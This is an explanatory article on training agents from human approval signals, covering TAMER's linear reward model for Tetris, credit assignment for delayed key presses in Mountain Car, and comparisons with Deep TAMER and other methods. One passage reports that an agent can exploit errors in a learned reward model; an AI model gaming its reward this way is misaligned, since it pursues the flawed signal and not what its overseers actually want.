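# Learning reward models from human evaluations of individual agent actions in games

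## What the trainer does and what the agent learns

In learning from evaluative feedback, a person, called the trainer, watches a computer agent act and signals approval or disapproval of what it has just done. The agent turns each signal into a number and fits a function, called the reward model, that predicts the number the trainer would give to any action in any situation. It then uses those predictions to choose its actions. The trainer writes no code and doesn't need to be able to do the task. Researchers took up the approach in the 2000s largely because agents that learn from scratch by trial and error can need anywhere from hundreds to hundreds of thousands of attempts. *Design Principles for Creating Human-Shapable Agents* (Knox, Fasel and Stone, 2009) gives the example of a robotic car, which cannot make a thousand attempts at driving a mountain road.

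Tetris was one of the first test cases. Shapes made of four blocks fall one at a time into a grid, a row disappears when it fills up, and the game ends when the stack passes the top. In *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, Knox and Stone (2009) describe an experiment in which the agent chose where to place each piece and the trainer pressed 'p' to approve or 'n' to disapprove. While one piece fell, the trainer judged where the previous one had landed. The trainer could press a key repeatedly to give stronger feedback, or give no feedback on a move.

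If a piece covers an empty cell and the trainer presses 'n' three times, the agent lowers the rating it predicts for similar placements. When it next faces a similar choice, another placement has a higher predicted rating, so the agent chooses that one. Because the feedback arrives one move late, the agent may repeat the mistake once before its predictions change. A session lasted about fifteen minutes.

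The trainer's feedback is recorded as a number, h, whose format varies between systems. *Pref-GUIDE* (2025), a related method, describes the feedback in TAMER (Knox and Stone's method) as a choice among −1, 0 and 1. That fits a single key press, though the Tetris trainers could press again to give stronger feedback. GUIDE, a method from 2024, accepts any value between −1 and 1, so a trainer can express mild approval.

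### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is the study of agents that learn from numerical reward. Its standard model of a task is the Markov decision process, which MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, define by its states, actions, probabilities of moving from one state to another, reward function and discount factor. Almost every disagreement about how to interpret a trainer's feedback concerns one of these terms.

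| Term | Meaning | In Tetris |
|---|---|---|
| State, s | The situation in which the agent must choose | The stack of blocks and the piece now falling |
| Action, a | A choice open to the agent in that state | One final resting place for the piece |
| Policy, π | The rule that gives each action its probability in each state | "Take the placement that keeps the stack lowest" |
| Environment reward, r | The number that the game's own code pays out | One point for each line cleared |
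| Return | The sum of all future reward, with later reward discounted | Lines cleared from now on, distant ones counting for less |
| Discount factor, γ | A number from 0 to 1 that sets the weight of later reward | At γ = 0 only the lines that this piece clears count |
| State value, V | The expected return from a state under the current policy | Lines to expect from this board if the agent plays as usual |
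| Action value, Q | The expected return after one particular action, with the current policy from then on | Lines to expect if this piece goes in the left corner |
| Advantage, A | Q minus V | How far the left corner beats the agent's usual play |

The return is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on, where γ is the discount factor. Suppose one placement clears a line at once, while another clears nothing now but lets the agent clear four lines two pieces later. Counting only these lines, at one point each, the first placement is worth 1 and the second 4γ². At γ = 0.9 the second is worth more, at 3.24. At γ = 0.5 the two tie. An agent with γ = 0, called a myopic agent, values them at 1 and 0 and takes the single line.

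The advantage takes a little more care, because it depends on the agent's habits as well as on the game. The state value is an average of the action values, weighted by how often the policy picks each action:

$$V^\pi(s) = \sum_a \pi(s,a)\,Q^\pi(s,a), \qquad A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$$

If a board has two possible placements, worth 10 and 4 lines, and the agent picks each half the time, V is 7 and the advantages are +3 and −3. If the agent then learns to always pick the better placement on this board, and its later play is unchanged, V rises to 10. The advantages fall to 0 and −6, even though each placement leads to the same results as before. A trainer who praises improvement, and stops praising a good move once it has become routine, gives feedback that changes in much the same way.

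### A task with its reward function removed

Knox and Stone start with a Markov decision process without the reward function, which they write as MDP\R. The game still has its states, actions and rules, but it doesn't tell the agent which outcomes are better. Instead, a trainer who understands some measure of performance watches the agent and occasionally gives it positive or negative numbers. Knox and Stone require only that these numbers correlate with the trainer's assessment of recent state-action pairs. The interactive shaping problem is to learn the best possible policy, according to the trainer's performance measure, from this input.

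The agent has to do well on a performance measure it never sees. Knox and Stone (2008), in *TAMER*, point to two kinds of task where this approach is useful. In some, the reward function is hard to write, as with driving fast while staying on the road and avoiding obstacles. In others, the right behaviour depends on whom the agent serves. Without a coded reward, the trainer alone decides what counts as correct, and can change their mind. *The Interactive Shaping Problem*, a short statement on the project's website, restricts the problem to tasks with a performance measure so that researchers can compare algorithms. In Tetris, the measure was the number of lines cleared.

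"Shaping" comes from animal training, where it means rewarding successively closer approximations to the desired behaviour. Reinforcement learning researchers often use it more narrowly, to mean adding a helpful signal to the environment reward. TAMER doesn't add to the environment reward, so Bahrpeyma (2026) classifies it as reward replacement in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*.

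The definition does not specify what the agent should maximise. The dissertation *Learning from human-generated reward* describes a solution as a mapping from human reward to an objective, chosen so that maximising the objective generally produces the behaviour the trainer wants. An agent could try to collect as much feedback as possible over the whole game, or it could treat each signal as a complete judgement of one action. MacGlashan and colleagues argue for a third interpretation, in which h is an advantage. The same key presses can produce different behaviour under each interpretation.

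### From raw signals to a reward model

The earliest systems interpreted human signals in the simplest way, as ordinary reward for a standard learner. Cobot was a program in LambdaMOO, a text-based online world whose users acted by typing verbs. In *Cobot*, Isbell, Shelton and colleagues gave it nine actions, such as introducing two users to each other or staying silent, and let anyone reward or punish it. A hug also counted as a weaker reward, and a spank as a weaker punishment. Between May and October 2000, Cobot took 63,123 of these actions and received 3,171 reward and punishment events from 254 users, roughly one event for every twenty actions.

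This worked well for Cobot's most active trainer, who supplied 594 of those events. Cobot learned a policy that chose that user's favourite, a word game known as a roll call, with probability 0.99. Most users gave too little feedback for it to learn any strong preference. The average reward, the usual measure of success, fell over the five months. Isbell and colleagues attributed this partly to boredom and partly to contentment, since users whose wishes Cobot had learned saw no need to keep rewarding it.

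The other forerunner was a simulated robot called Sophie, which learned to bake a cake in a virtual kitchen. Its trainers used a slider to send values between −1 and 1, and the learning algorithm added these to the environment reward. According to MIT Media Lab's *Sophie's Kitchen*, 17 of 18 participants taught it the task. Thomaz and Breazeal (2006), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, found that people rewarded what they hoped the agent would do next as well as what it had already done. When Sophie faced an empty bowl or tray on a shelf, 15 of the 18 rewarded that object even though Sophie had never touched it. Thomaz and Breazeal then modified the robot to accept guidance as well as feedback, and in a second user study it learned significantly better on several measures.

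So raw signals can teach an agent something, at least in tasks with nine actions or one small kitchen, but Knox and colleagues object to treating them as reward. A reward function in a Markov decision process is fixed and depends on the current step, whereas a person responds late and may change standards along the way. Adding the trainer's signals to the game score also requires deciding how many points a key press is worth, which would take tuning for each game and probably for each trainer.

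An alternative is to assume that the trainer has a function H that assigns a number to each action in each state, and to learn an estimate of it, Ĥ. This is ordinary supervised learning, with the state and action as the example and the trainer's feedback as the label. It helps most when states rarely repeat. A Tetris board ten columns wide and twenty rows high has more than 2²⁰⁰ possible states, so feedback on one board is of little use unless it carries over to similar boards.

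A standard learner can also generalise, as Cobot's did, but it generalises an estimate of feedback accumulated over time. That estimate depends on both how good an action is and how often somebody happened to respond. If silence counts as a reward of zero, a good action's estimated value starts to fall as soon as the trainer stops praising it. A separate reward model can skip the silent moments and leave its prediction unchanged.

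The same model can replace a trainer who has left. In GUIDE, according to *Pref-GUIDE*, the reward model estimates the missing human feedback, and training continues on the estimates. Such a substitute is almost necessary for large learning systems. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) judged direct human reward impractical for agents that need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. With a learned reward function, they needed feedback on less than 1% of their agent's interactions. However, an agent can exploit errors in the predicted reward, and Christiano and colleagues found that they had to keep collecting feedback during training to prevent this.

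### Demonstrations and comparisons

In a demonstration, the person performs the task and the agent learns from the example. A demonstration is usually much longer than one action, and *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives a whole episode as typical. It conveys a lot at once, but it requires someone who can do the task, whereas many people who can't fly a helicopter can tell when one is flying badly.

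In a comparison, the person sees two short clips of the agent and says which is better. Christiano and colleagues used clips of one to two seconds and fitted a reward function that tends to give the preferred clip the higher total reward. In the scheme of *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025), a rating sets the predicted reward equal to a given number, while a comparison only selects one of two pieces of behaviour. The person making comparisons therefore doesn't have to apply a numerical scale consistently.

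Comparisons also have a theoretical advantage over demonstrations. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) proves that, when rewards are weighted sums of features, comparisons can narrow down the possible reward functions further than demonstrations can. This is because a comparison can rank any two courses of action, while a demonstration only bears on alternatives from the same starting state. The standard method for training language models on human feedback also uses pairwise judgements. But one practical advantage of single-action evaluation is that the trainer can do it live, without stopping to review clips.

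### What the method assumes about the trainer

All of this depends on the human trainer. Knox and colleagues offered their main claims about trainers as conjectures and said that nobody had tested them experimentally.

A TAMER agent is myopic, meaning that it takes the action with the highest predicted immediate feedback. Knox and Stone justify this by assuming that the trainer has already considered the action's long-term effects. For instance, a checkers trainer may punish a move that loses no piece but leads to a lost position later. Such feedback resembles an action value more than a reward. But if a Tetris trainer praises every cleared line and ignores moves that set up clearing four at once, the agent will also learn to favor immediate clears over larger ones later.

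The trainer should also be consistent over time, giving the same action in the same state roughly the same evaluation. Knox and colleagues doubted from the start that trainers would do this. They compare the trainer to someone teaching a dog to touch a circle on a wall, who at first rewards it for coming near the wall and later only for touching it. The written instructions for the Tetris experiment encouraged something similar. If a wanted move was not appearing, they advised trainers to give negative feedback more often and positive feedback less often until it did, and then to reward it heavily. Feedback given this way depends on the agent's current behaviour, so a model that weights all of it equally will mix evaluations made by different standards.

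Finally, the trainer has to be attentive. In a game that gives a reward only at the end, a standard learner must work out which of many moves led to the result, a problem called credit assignment. Knox and Stone argue that an attentive trainer largely removes this problem by responding soon after the action. Trainers may not respond that reliably, though. Of Cobot's 254 users, 218 gave it 20 or fewer rewards and punishments in five months. When no key press comes, the agent has no direct way to tell whether the trainer is satisfied or has looked away.

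## Fitting a reward model to key presses: TAMER and Tetris

TAMER stands for Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement. The framework leaves the form of the reward model open. Any supervised learner will do if it can take in new examples one at a time and generalise to states it hasn't met. For Tetris, Knox and Stone chose about the simplest model there is. They describe each action by a list of numbers, called features, and predict the trainer's feedback as a weighted sum of those numbers:

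$$\hat H(s,a)=\sum_i w_i\,f_i(s,a)$$

Only the weights change during training. They all start at zero, so before the first key press the model predicts the same feedback for every action and the agent picks one at random.

### The loop

The algorithm repeats the same few steps for every action. In the general version that Knox and Stone published in 2009, the agent:

1. reads h, the feedback that has arrived since its last action;
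2. skips to step 5 if h is 0;
3. computes the error, h − Ĥ(s,a), for the action the trainer was judging;
4. changes each weight by step size × error × feature;
5. looks at the new state, predicts the feedback for every available action and takes the action with the highest prediction;
6. stores the features of that action, waits for the next time step and goes back to step 1.

With α for the step size, step 4 is

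$$w_i \leftarrow w_i + \alpha\,\bigl(h-\hat H(s,a)\bigr)\,f_i(s,a)$$

If the trainer liked the action more than the model predicted, the error is positive and the predicted feedback for similar actions goes up. Each feature's weight changes in proportion to the feature's value for that action, so the weight of a feature with a value of zero stays the same. The step size is the only number the programmer has to tune by hand.

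Step 2 treats silence as missing data, because silence could mean either that the trainer is satisfied or that they have looked away. As a result, a trainer can't mark a move as exactly neutral.

Step 3 assumes that the action the trainer was judging is known. In Tetris, that action is always the previous placement. In faster games, the agent has to spread each signal over several recent actions, according to how likely each is to have prompted it.

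### Describing a placement

Knox and Stone summarised the board with features that Dimitri Bertsekas and John Tsitsiklis had used in 1996: the height of each of the ten columns, the height of the tallest column, the nine differences in height between neighbouring columns, and the number of holes (empty cells with at least one block above them in the same column). Knox and Stone reported 22 features, but their list adds up to 21. Algorta and Şimşek also give 21 for the same set in *The Game of Tetris in Machine Learning* (2019). The 22nd may be a constant, which many linear models include.

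The agent chooses a final position for each piece instead of steering it left or right as it falls. A subroutine lists every legal position, and the median number of choices is 17, according to Algorta and Şimşek. For each one, the agent works out the board that would result, with any completed lines removed but before the next piece appears. It then subtracts the current board's features from those of the resulting board. These differences are the f in the formulas above. A placement that creates two holes has the value 2 for the holes feature, however many holes the board already had.

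The subtraction affects how the agent learns but not how it compares placements, because all of them start from the same board. Suppose the board has twelve holes and the trainer praises a placement that adds none. If the features described the whole resulting board, the update would credit some of the praise to the twelve holes, and the agent would start to favour boards with holes. With differences, the holes feature is 0 and its weight does not change.

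Knox and colleagues also tried to model feedback as a function of the state alone, but they saw no appreciable learning. They explain that such a model has to rank all states correctly by preference, which is very hard in a game with as many states as Tetris. A model of states and actions only has to rank the best action first within each state.

### One update by hand

Take just two of the features, the number of holes and the height of the tallest column, with both weights at zero and a step size of 0.1. The agent places a piece that adds two holes and one row of height, and the trainer presses 'n' once, so h = −1. The predicted feedback was 0, which makes the error −1. The new weights are

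$$w_{\text{holes}} = 0 + 0.1\times(-1)\times 2 = -0.2, \qquad w_{\text{height}} = 0 + 0.1\times(-1)\times 1 = -0.1$$

The agent has two options for the next piece. Placement A adds one hole and no height, while placement B adds three rows of height and no holes. The predicted feedback is −0.2 for A and −0.3 for B, so the agent chooses A.

A trainer who thinks holes are worse than height will dislike this and press 'n' again. The prediction for A was −0.2, so the error is now −0.8. Only the weight on holes changes, by 0.1 × (−0.8) × 1, because A didn't affect the height. The table shows how the weights change as the same choice recurs and the trainer keeps objecting to A.

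| Stage | Weight on holes | Weight on height | Prediction for A | Prediction for B | Agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the first 'n' | −0.2 | −0.1 | −0.2 | −0.3 | A |
| After one 'n' for A | −0.28 | −0.1 | −0.28 | −0.3 | A |
| After two | −0.352 | −0.1 | −0.352 | −0.3 | B |

A trainer who pressed 'n' three times when A first appeared would have achieved this immediately. With h = −3, the error is −2.8, and the weight on holes drops to −0.48.

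The step size of 0.1 keeps the arithmetic simple, but it is too large for real use. If the first placement had added five holes and no height, the weight on holes would have gone to −0.5 and the prediction for the same placement to −2.5, far past the trainer's −1. On their website, Knox and Stone advise programmers to use a step size of 0.01 or less and to scale the features to roughly similar ranges.

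### Why so little feedback can be enough

TAMER's update looks almost the same as the one in Sarsa, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that estimates action values. The difference is in the number that each algorithm tries to match. Sarsa's error is

$$r + \gamma\,Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)$$

where s′ and a′ are the next state and action. The target, r + γQ(s′,a′), contains the model's own estimate of what will happen later. Early in training that estimate is mostly wrong, so the algorithm learns from its own mistakes until real rewards gradually correct them. If γ is 0 and h takes the place of r, the error becomes h − Ĥ(s,a). The target is now simply the number that the trainer gave, as in any supervised learning task.

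Programmers can therefore turn a working Sarsa agent into a TAMER agent with a few edits. Besides those two changes, Knox and Stone recommend skipping the update when h is 0, always choosing the action with the highest prediction, removing the mechanism that passes reward back to earlier actions, and considering a smaller step size. The method was still in use in 2024, when *Prosody as a Teaching Signal for Agent Learning* described an agent with the same zero-feedback rule and a step size of 0.01, though with a separate model for each action.

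A step size that small leaves the predictions a long way from the trainer's numbers. In the worked example, it would have moved the prediction for the first placement from 0 to −0.05, when the trainer had given −1. A fifteen-minute session may never close the gap. But the agent only uses its predictions to compare actions, so Knox and Stone ask for no more than the right order:

$$\hat H(s,a_1) > \hat H(s,a_2) \iff H(s,a_1) > H(s,a_2)$$

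If the trainer would give +2 to one placement and +1 to another, a model that predicts 0.06 and 0.02 still leads the agent to choose the first. The agent takes only its top-ranked action, so the model can rank the other actions in the wrong order without affecting play.

Algorta and Şimşek describe earlier work showing that a Tetris player can rule out many placements without knowing the exact weights. If one placement is better than another on at least one feature and worse on none, the other is never the right choice. Discarding these inferior placements cut the median number of options from 17 to 3. The result may not carry over exactly to Knox and Stone's features, but it suggests that an agent could play passably after a few dozen key presses because weights with the right signs are enough to rule out most bad placements.

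The order that the trainer wants may change during the session, however, since trainers tend to raise their standards as the agent improves. Knox and Stone therefore recommend algorithms that give recent feedback more weight, and the update in step 4 does this automatically. In the simplest case, with a single feature that always equals 1, it reduces to

$$w \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,w + \alpha h$$

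Each update multiplies the influence of all earlier feedback by 1 − α, where α is the step size. Feedback from twenty updates ago counts about 12% as much as the latest when α is 0.1, but about 82% as much when α is the recommended 0.01. An agent with the smaller step size is therefore slow to unlearn a standard that the trainer has dropped. *Pref-GUIDE* addresses this problem by comparing only feedback that the trainer gave within a short time window.

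The agent always takes the action with the highest prediction. Designers of reinforcement learning agents usually make them act at random some of the time, because an agent that never tries anything else may never find out that another action is better. Knox and Stone found that a TAMER agent didn't need this. A trainer who keeps objecting to bad moves forces the agent to try new ones. In the worked example, the agent tried placement B only because the trainer had pushed the prediction for A below the prediction for B. But a trainer who doesn't know that a better move exists, and is content with A, will never cause the agent to try B.

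Later evidence from Tetris supports the same conclusion. In *How humans teach agents*, Knox, Glass and colleagues compared agents that always took the top-ranked placement with agents that sometimes took a lower-ranked one, occasionally the worst available. The agents that always took the top-ranked placement learned to play significantly better. The experiment wasn't a fair test of exploration in general, though, because the lower-ranked moves were partly meant to provoke the trainer into giving more feedback. Knox and colleagues suspect that bad placements taught the agent to tell mediocre moves from terrible ones, which is little help in finding the best. The trainers may also have become frustrated.

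### The experiment

Nine people trained Tetris agents. Five were well versed in artificial intelligence and four had no background in computer science. Knox and Stone did not tell them how the agent learned or which features it used. Each trainer completed three runs of ten games. The first two were practice, and the published scores come from the third. The prize for training the agent with the highest total score was a choice between a bottle of Russian vodka and a meal out.

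In the third game the agents cleared an average of 65.89 lines. A line has ten cells and a piece fills four, so that takes at least 165 pieces. Before training, the agents place pieces at random and clear almost no lines. People from both groups trained successful agents, but Knox and Stone say they would need more data to tell whether one group did better.

Nine games give only a rough estimate of a Tetris player's average score. Thiery and Scherrer (2009), in *Building Controllers for Tetris*, explain that the standard deviation of a fixed player's scores is about as large as their average. They give a 95% margin of error of roughly 2/√N times the average for N games. With nine games, the margin is two thirds of the average, which puts the true average somewhere between 22 and 110 lines. The real uncertainty is probably greater, because the nine games came from nine different agents.

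Most trainers had stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game, saying they didn't think they could train the agent to play any better. Most agents therefore had fixed weights from the sixth game on, so later changes in the average score are weak evidence of learning. The average was much higher in the ninth game than in the others because one agent cleared 809 lines. That game alone added about 90 lines to the average across nine trainers, more than the entire average for game three.

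Luck alone probably doesn't explain the 809 lines, although Knox and Stone attribute them to the randomness of Tetris. Thiery and Scherrer report that a fixed player's scores roughly follow an exponential distribution, under which an agent that averages 66 lines would reach 809 about once in 200,000 games. More likely, one trainer had produced a much better agent than the others.

### Comparison with agents that learn from the game score

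Knox and Stone set their result beside published scores for four programs that had learned Tetris from the score alone, without a trainer.

| Method | Lines per game at game 3 | Lines per game at peak | Games needed to reach peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAMER | 65.89 | 65.89 | 3 |
| Relational reinforcement learning (RRL-KBR) | 5 | 50 | 120 |
| Policy iteration | About 0; no learning until game 100 | 3,183 | 1,500 |
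| Genetic algorithm | About 0; no learning until game 500 | 586,103 | 3,000 |
| Cross-entropy method | About 0; no learning until game 100 | 348,895 | 5,000 |

TAMER reached a decent level in less than a tenth as many games as any other method, which is what matters when each game takes a lot of time or money. But the genetic algorithm ended up almost 9,000 times better than TAMER. At the algorithm's peak, an average game would take about 1.5 million pieces.

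The zeros in the table come partly from the way the other programs worked. The cross-entropy method draws a batch of random weight settings, plays with each, keeps the best scorers and draws the next batch from around those, so it can't improve until it has finished the first batch. The program that used policy iteration also analysed several games at a time. Knox and Stone mention that it already cleared about 30 lines per game with its initial weights, which its designers had set by hand. The entry of about 0 for its third game seems inconsistent with that.

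TAMER is more comparable to algorithms that also update their weights after each move. Knox and Stone tried one, a version of Sarsa, but it cleared only about 30 lines per game after hundreds of games. The relational learner's creators had also tested a version that cleared about 42 lines in its third game, not far from TAMER's result. They rejected it because it had lost its skill by the fifth game and eventually played worse than random.

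Other programs that fitted a function to Tetris had similar trouble. In every case where Knox and Stone could find the data, the program's score fell to less than half its peak as training continued. They report that TAMER clearly didn't unlearn in this way. Their evidence is an agent that one of them trained, since most of the volunteers stopped giving feedback too early to test the claim.

Small differences in the rules can also change Tetris scores a great deal. Thiery and Scherrer ran one well-known program in two versions that differed only in whether it considered moves that would end the game at once. It cleared 5.2 million lines on average when it ignored those moves and 850,000 when it didn't. They also point out that a 2005 paper by the group behind the genetic algorithm studied only programs that could see the next piece as well as the current one, which makes the game easier.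 The 586,103 lines come from an earlier paper by the same group, whose program may have had the same advantage. Differences like these could easily account for the gap between TAMER's 66 lines and the relational learner's 50, but not for the gap between 66 and several hundred thousand.

### Why the scores stayed low

Knox and Stone analyzed the low peak informally and thought its most likely cause was updating the weights after every signal with a constant step size. With a constant step size, the last key press of a session can move the weights as far as the first, so they never settle. This also lets the agent adapt when the trainer's standards change, so there is a trade-off between keeping up with the trainer and fitting the feedback precisely. They also noted that standard algorithms with this kind of update had repeatedly failed at Tetris.

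They also suggested that a weighted sum of these features might be good enough to choose excellent placements but not to predict feedback. A weighted sum counts a new hole as equally bad whether the stack is low or nearly at the top of the board. A trainer who minds holes much more when the stack is high gives feedback that no set of weights can match. The update then keeps adjusting the weights to reduce errors that it can't remove, and it may not arrive at the weights that produce the best play.

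There is good evidence for the first half of this suggestion. The cross-entropy program also chose placements by a weighted sum, and Thiery and Scherrer say that it used the same board features as Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis, though Algorta and Şimşek list a different set. If Thiery and Scherrer are right, copying the program's weights into the TAMER agent would make it choose the same placements and clear around 350,000 lines. In that case, the agent cleared only 66 lines because training didn't find weights that good, not because the features limited it.

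In *Approximate Dynamic Programming Finally Performs Well in the Game of Tetris* (2013), Gabillon, Ghavamzadeh and Scherrer tested a similar idea on programs that learn from the score. They proposed that good Tetris policies are easier to represent than the expected future scores that many algorithms try to estimate. On a small board with the Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis features, a cross-entropy program, which searches directly for good weights, cleared about 500 lines, while a program that estimated future scores cleared about 350. With better features, the cross-entropy program cleared 3,000 lines and the other only 400. Their own method, which also searched among policies, produced a player that averaged 51 million lines on the full board, a record at the time. None of these programs had to predict a person's feedback, so the results support Knox and Stone's suggestion only by analogy.

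The trainers may also have limited the agents' scores. Knox and Stone expected an agent's score to depend on how much its trainer could tell it, and a person who watches for fifteen minutes may not know which placements would keep a game going for hundreds of thousands of lines. The experiment can't separate this from the other explanations, because a trainer whose model was unable to represent what they wanted would see the same lack of progress and might give up at the same point.

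At least some of the shortfall came from the particular program. Knox and Stone's 2010 paper *Training a Tetris Agent via Interactive Shaping* reported an improved version whose final scores were "anecdotally five to ten times as high", or roughly 330 to 660 lines. *How humans teach agents* used agents with 46 features and had enough trainers to show how much results varied between them. In a test near the end of training, 47 of 79 agents cleared more than 100 lines per game, 23 cleared one line or none, and only two cleared between 5 and 20.

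## Matching late feedback to the right action

Tetris is slow enough for the trainer to judge each placement separately, but many games are faster. In Mountain Car, the other game in Knox and Stone's 2009 experiments, the agent acts about every 150 milliseconds. People need much longer than that to judge something and press a key. *A Need for Speed* (Peng, MacGlashan and colleagues, 2016) cites average response times of 540 to 1,094 milliseconds from a 1984 study by William Hockley. By the time such a response arrives, the agent has taken three to seven more actions.

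An agent that applied all feedback to its latest action would often learn the wrong thing. In Mountain Car, a car starts between two steep hills and has to go back and forth to gain the momentum to reach the top. Suppose the trainer presses a key to object to a push to the left, but the car is already pushing right when the signal arrives. The agent then lowers the reward it predicts for pushing right, which may be exactly what the trainer wanted it to do.

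Programmers can slow down a simulated game but not a real helicopter, and Knox and Stone point out that slowing a game may change the character of the task. From experience, they considered several seconds between actions slow enough for trainers to judge single actions and several actions per second too fast, but they never measured where the limit lies.

### Dividing the credit

TAMER's solution assumes that every signal is about exactly one action. The agent doesn't know which one, so the programmer chooses a probability density, f, for the delay between an action and the trainer's response. An action's credit is the probability that the trainer was responding to it. If the action began b seconds before the signal and ended e seconds before it, the credit is

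$$c=\int_{e}^{b} f(x)\,dx$$

The credits for one signal add up to 1. The agent keeps a short history of recent actions and drops those too old to plausibly be the target. Knox and Stone always set the density to zero for delays under 0.2 seconds, assuming people can't respond faster.

For Mountain Car, they treated every delay between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds as equally likely. A flat density over 0.4 seconds has a height of 2.5 per second, so an action's credit is 2.5 times the number of seconds it spent inside that window. If the key press arrives just as an action ends, the four latest actions get these credits:

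| Action | Seconds before the key press | Seconds inside the window | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest | 0 to 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| Second latest | 0.15 to 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Third latest | 0.30 to 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.375 |
| Fourth latest | 0.45 to 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.375 |

If the key press comes 0.05 seconds into a new action instead, the two latest actions get nothing and the three before them get 0.375, 0.375 and 0.25.

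Trainers aren't always judging a single action; someone watching Mountain Car may well be praising a whole run-up. Knox and Stone accept this and expect it to do little harm, since the agent already spreads the credit over neighbouring actions.

Researchers agree less about the shape of the density. Knox and colleagues proposed a gamma distribution, which rises quickly to a peak and then tails off, because it resembles Hockley's histograms of response times, but the Mountain Car agents used a flat density. In *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback*, Poole and Lee (2021) describe the best choice as largely unexplored. COACH, the rival method from MacGlashan and colleagues, uses an eligibility trace, which is a fading record of past actions, to spread feedback over those actions.

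### Two loss functions

Once the agent has the credits, it needs a rule for updating its predictions. TAMER compares the trainer's signal with the credit-weighted sum of the predictions for all the actions in the window. Deep TAMER, a 2017 version for games that the agent sees as screen images, compares the signal with each prediction separately and weights each squared error by the credit:

$$L_{\text{TAMER}}=\Bigl(h-\sum_i c_i\hat H_i\Bigr)^2 \qquad\qquad L_{\text{Deep TAMER}}=\sum_i c_i\bigl(h-\hat H_i\bigr)^2$$

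Here Ĥᵢ is the predicted feedback for action i. *Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017) prints TAMER's loss with the square on each prediction instead of on the whole difference. This is probably a misprint, because it doesn't match Knox and Stone's algorithm.

Take two actions with a credit of 0.5 each and predictions of +2 and 0. The trainer gives +1. The weighted sum of the predictions is also 1, so TAMER's error is zero and the agent changes nothing. Deep TAMER's loss is 0.5 × (1 − 2)² + 0.5 × (1 − 0)² = 1, and the update lowers the first prediction and raises the second. In general, when the credits add up to 1,

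$$L_{\text{Deep TAMER}} = L_{\text{TAMER}} + \sum_i c_i\bigl(\hat H_i-\bar H\bigr)^2$$

where H̄ is the credit-weighted average of the predictions. The extra term is the variance of the predictions within the window. Deep TAMER therefore pushes the predictions for neighbouring actions towards each other, while TAMER lets them differ as long as their average fits the feedback.

Warnell and colleagues suggest that their loss better reflects the idea that a signal applies to individual actions. But if each signal has one target, there is a good argument for TAMER's older loss. Suppose a trainer always gives +1 for action A and −1 for action B, and each window contains two actions with equal credit. The signal is always +1 when both actions are A and always −1 when both are B. When the window has one of each, the signal is +1 or −1 equally often, so it averages 0. Predictions of +1 for A and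 −1 for B match all three averages, so TAMER's loss leads to the right answer.

Deep TAMER's loss sets each prediction to the average of the signals that reached that action, including those meant for the neighbouring action. If all combinations of A and B are equally common, the predictions are +0.5 and −0.5. They are still in the right order, which is all a myopic agent needs. But with n equally credited actions in the window, the predictions shrink to +1/n and −1/n, so a small amount of noise could reverse the order when the window is long.

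Neither loss can separate two actions that always occur together. Warnell and colleagues also didn't compare the losses with everything else held equal. The TAMER agents in their experiment also had a simpler model and learned from each signal only once, so the Deep TAMER agents' better results don't show which loss is better.

Poole and Lee describe a third option, which gives each action a single label, the sum of all the signals that followed it, each multiplied by the action's credit for that signal. Knox, Stone and Breazeal (2013) used this method in *Training a Robot via Human Feedback* to teach a wheeled robot called Nexi. If an action has a credit of 0.25 for a single +1 and receives no other feedback, its label is 0.25. This in effect turns uncertainty about which action the trainer meant into mild approval, whereas Deep TAMER would give the action a label of 1 and a weight of 0.25.

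### Mountain Car

Nineteen people trained Mountain Car agents, using the flat window from 0.2 to 0.6 seconds. Each completed three runs of twenty attempts at the hill. The first run was practice, and Knox and Stone combined the results of the other two. An agent lost one point every time step, so its score shows how quickly it reached the goal.

Knox and Stone compared the trained agents with two versions of Sarsa that used the same kind of linear model but learned from the score. They tuned Sarsa-3 for the best total score over three attempts and Sarsa-20 for the best total over twenty.

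| Agents | Compared with Sarsa-3 | Compared with Sarsa-20 |
|---|---|---|
| All trainers, average | Consistently better | Better for the first five attempts, then about equal |
| Best five trainers | Consistently better | Consistently better |
| Worst five trainers | Not stated | Somewhat worse |

On average, the TAMER agents also had a better cumulative score than either Sarsa agent throughout the run. The four trainers without a computer science background did as well as the other fifteen, or slightly better.

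The comparison was fairly generous to Sarsa, since its twenty attempts don't include the at least fifty rounds of testing used to tune it. The gap between the best and worst trainers probably overstates the difference in skill. Knox and Stone picked the two groups by their results over all three runs, including the two they then reported, so luck partly determined who was in each group.

The experiment shows that people can train an agent that acts too fast for them to judge its actions one by one. It didn't include a TAMER agent without the credit scheme, so it doesn't show how much the scheme helped.

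Arakawa, Kobayashi and colleagues (2018), in *DQN-TAMER*, came closer to testing this, but with a program instead of a human trainer. Their agent moved through a small maze, and the program gave it +1 for a step towards the goal and −1 for any other step. The feedback arrived zero, one or two steps late, with probabilities of 30%, 60% and 10%. Arakawa and colleagues started with a deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that learns action values from the environment reward. When they added immediate feedback directly to that reward, the agent did better than an ordinary DQN. When they added late feedback in the same way, the advantage disappeared.

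Their own agent learned a separate model of the feedback and spread each signal equally over three steps. It outperformed the other agents, even though the equal split didn't match the true delays. It also differed from those agents in other ways, so not all of its lead comes from handling the delay. The feedback came from a program that was never more than two steps late, which is easier to learn from than a person's feedback.

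### Waiting for the pins to fall

Hockley's response times are a poor guide when the trainer waits to see how an action turns out. Warnell and colleagues found this in the Atari game Bowling, where the agent acts about twenty times a second. The agent positions a bowler, releases the ball and can apply spin once as the ball rolls down the lane. Trainers tended to wait to see how many pins fell before giving feedback, typically two to four seconds after the relevant throw or spin.

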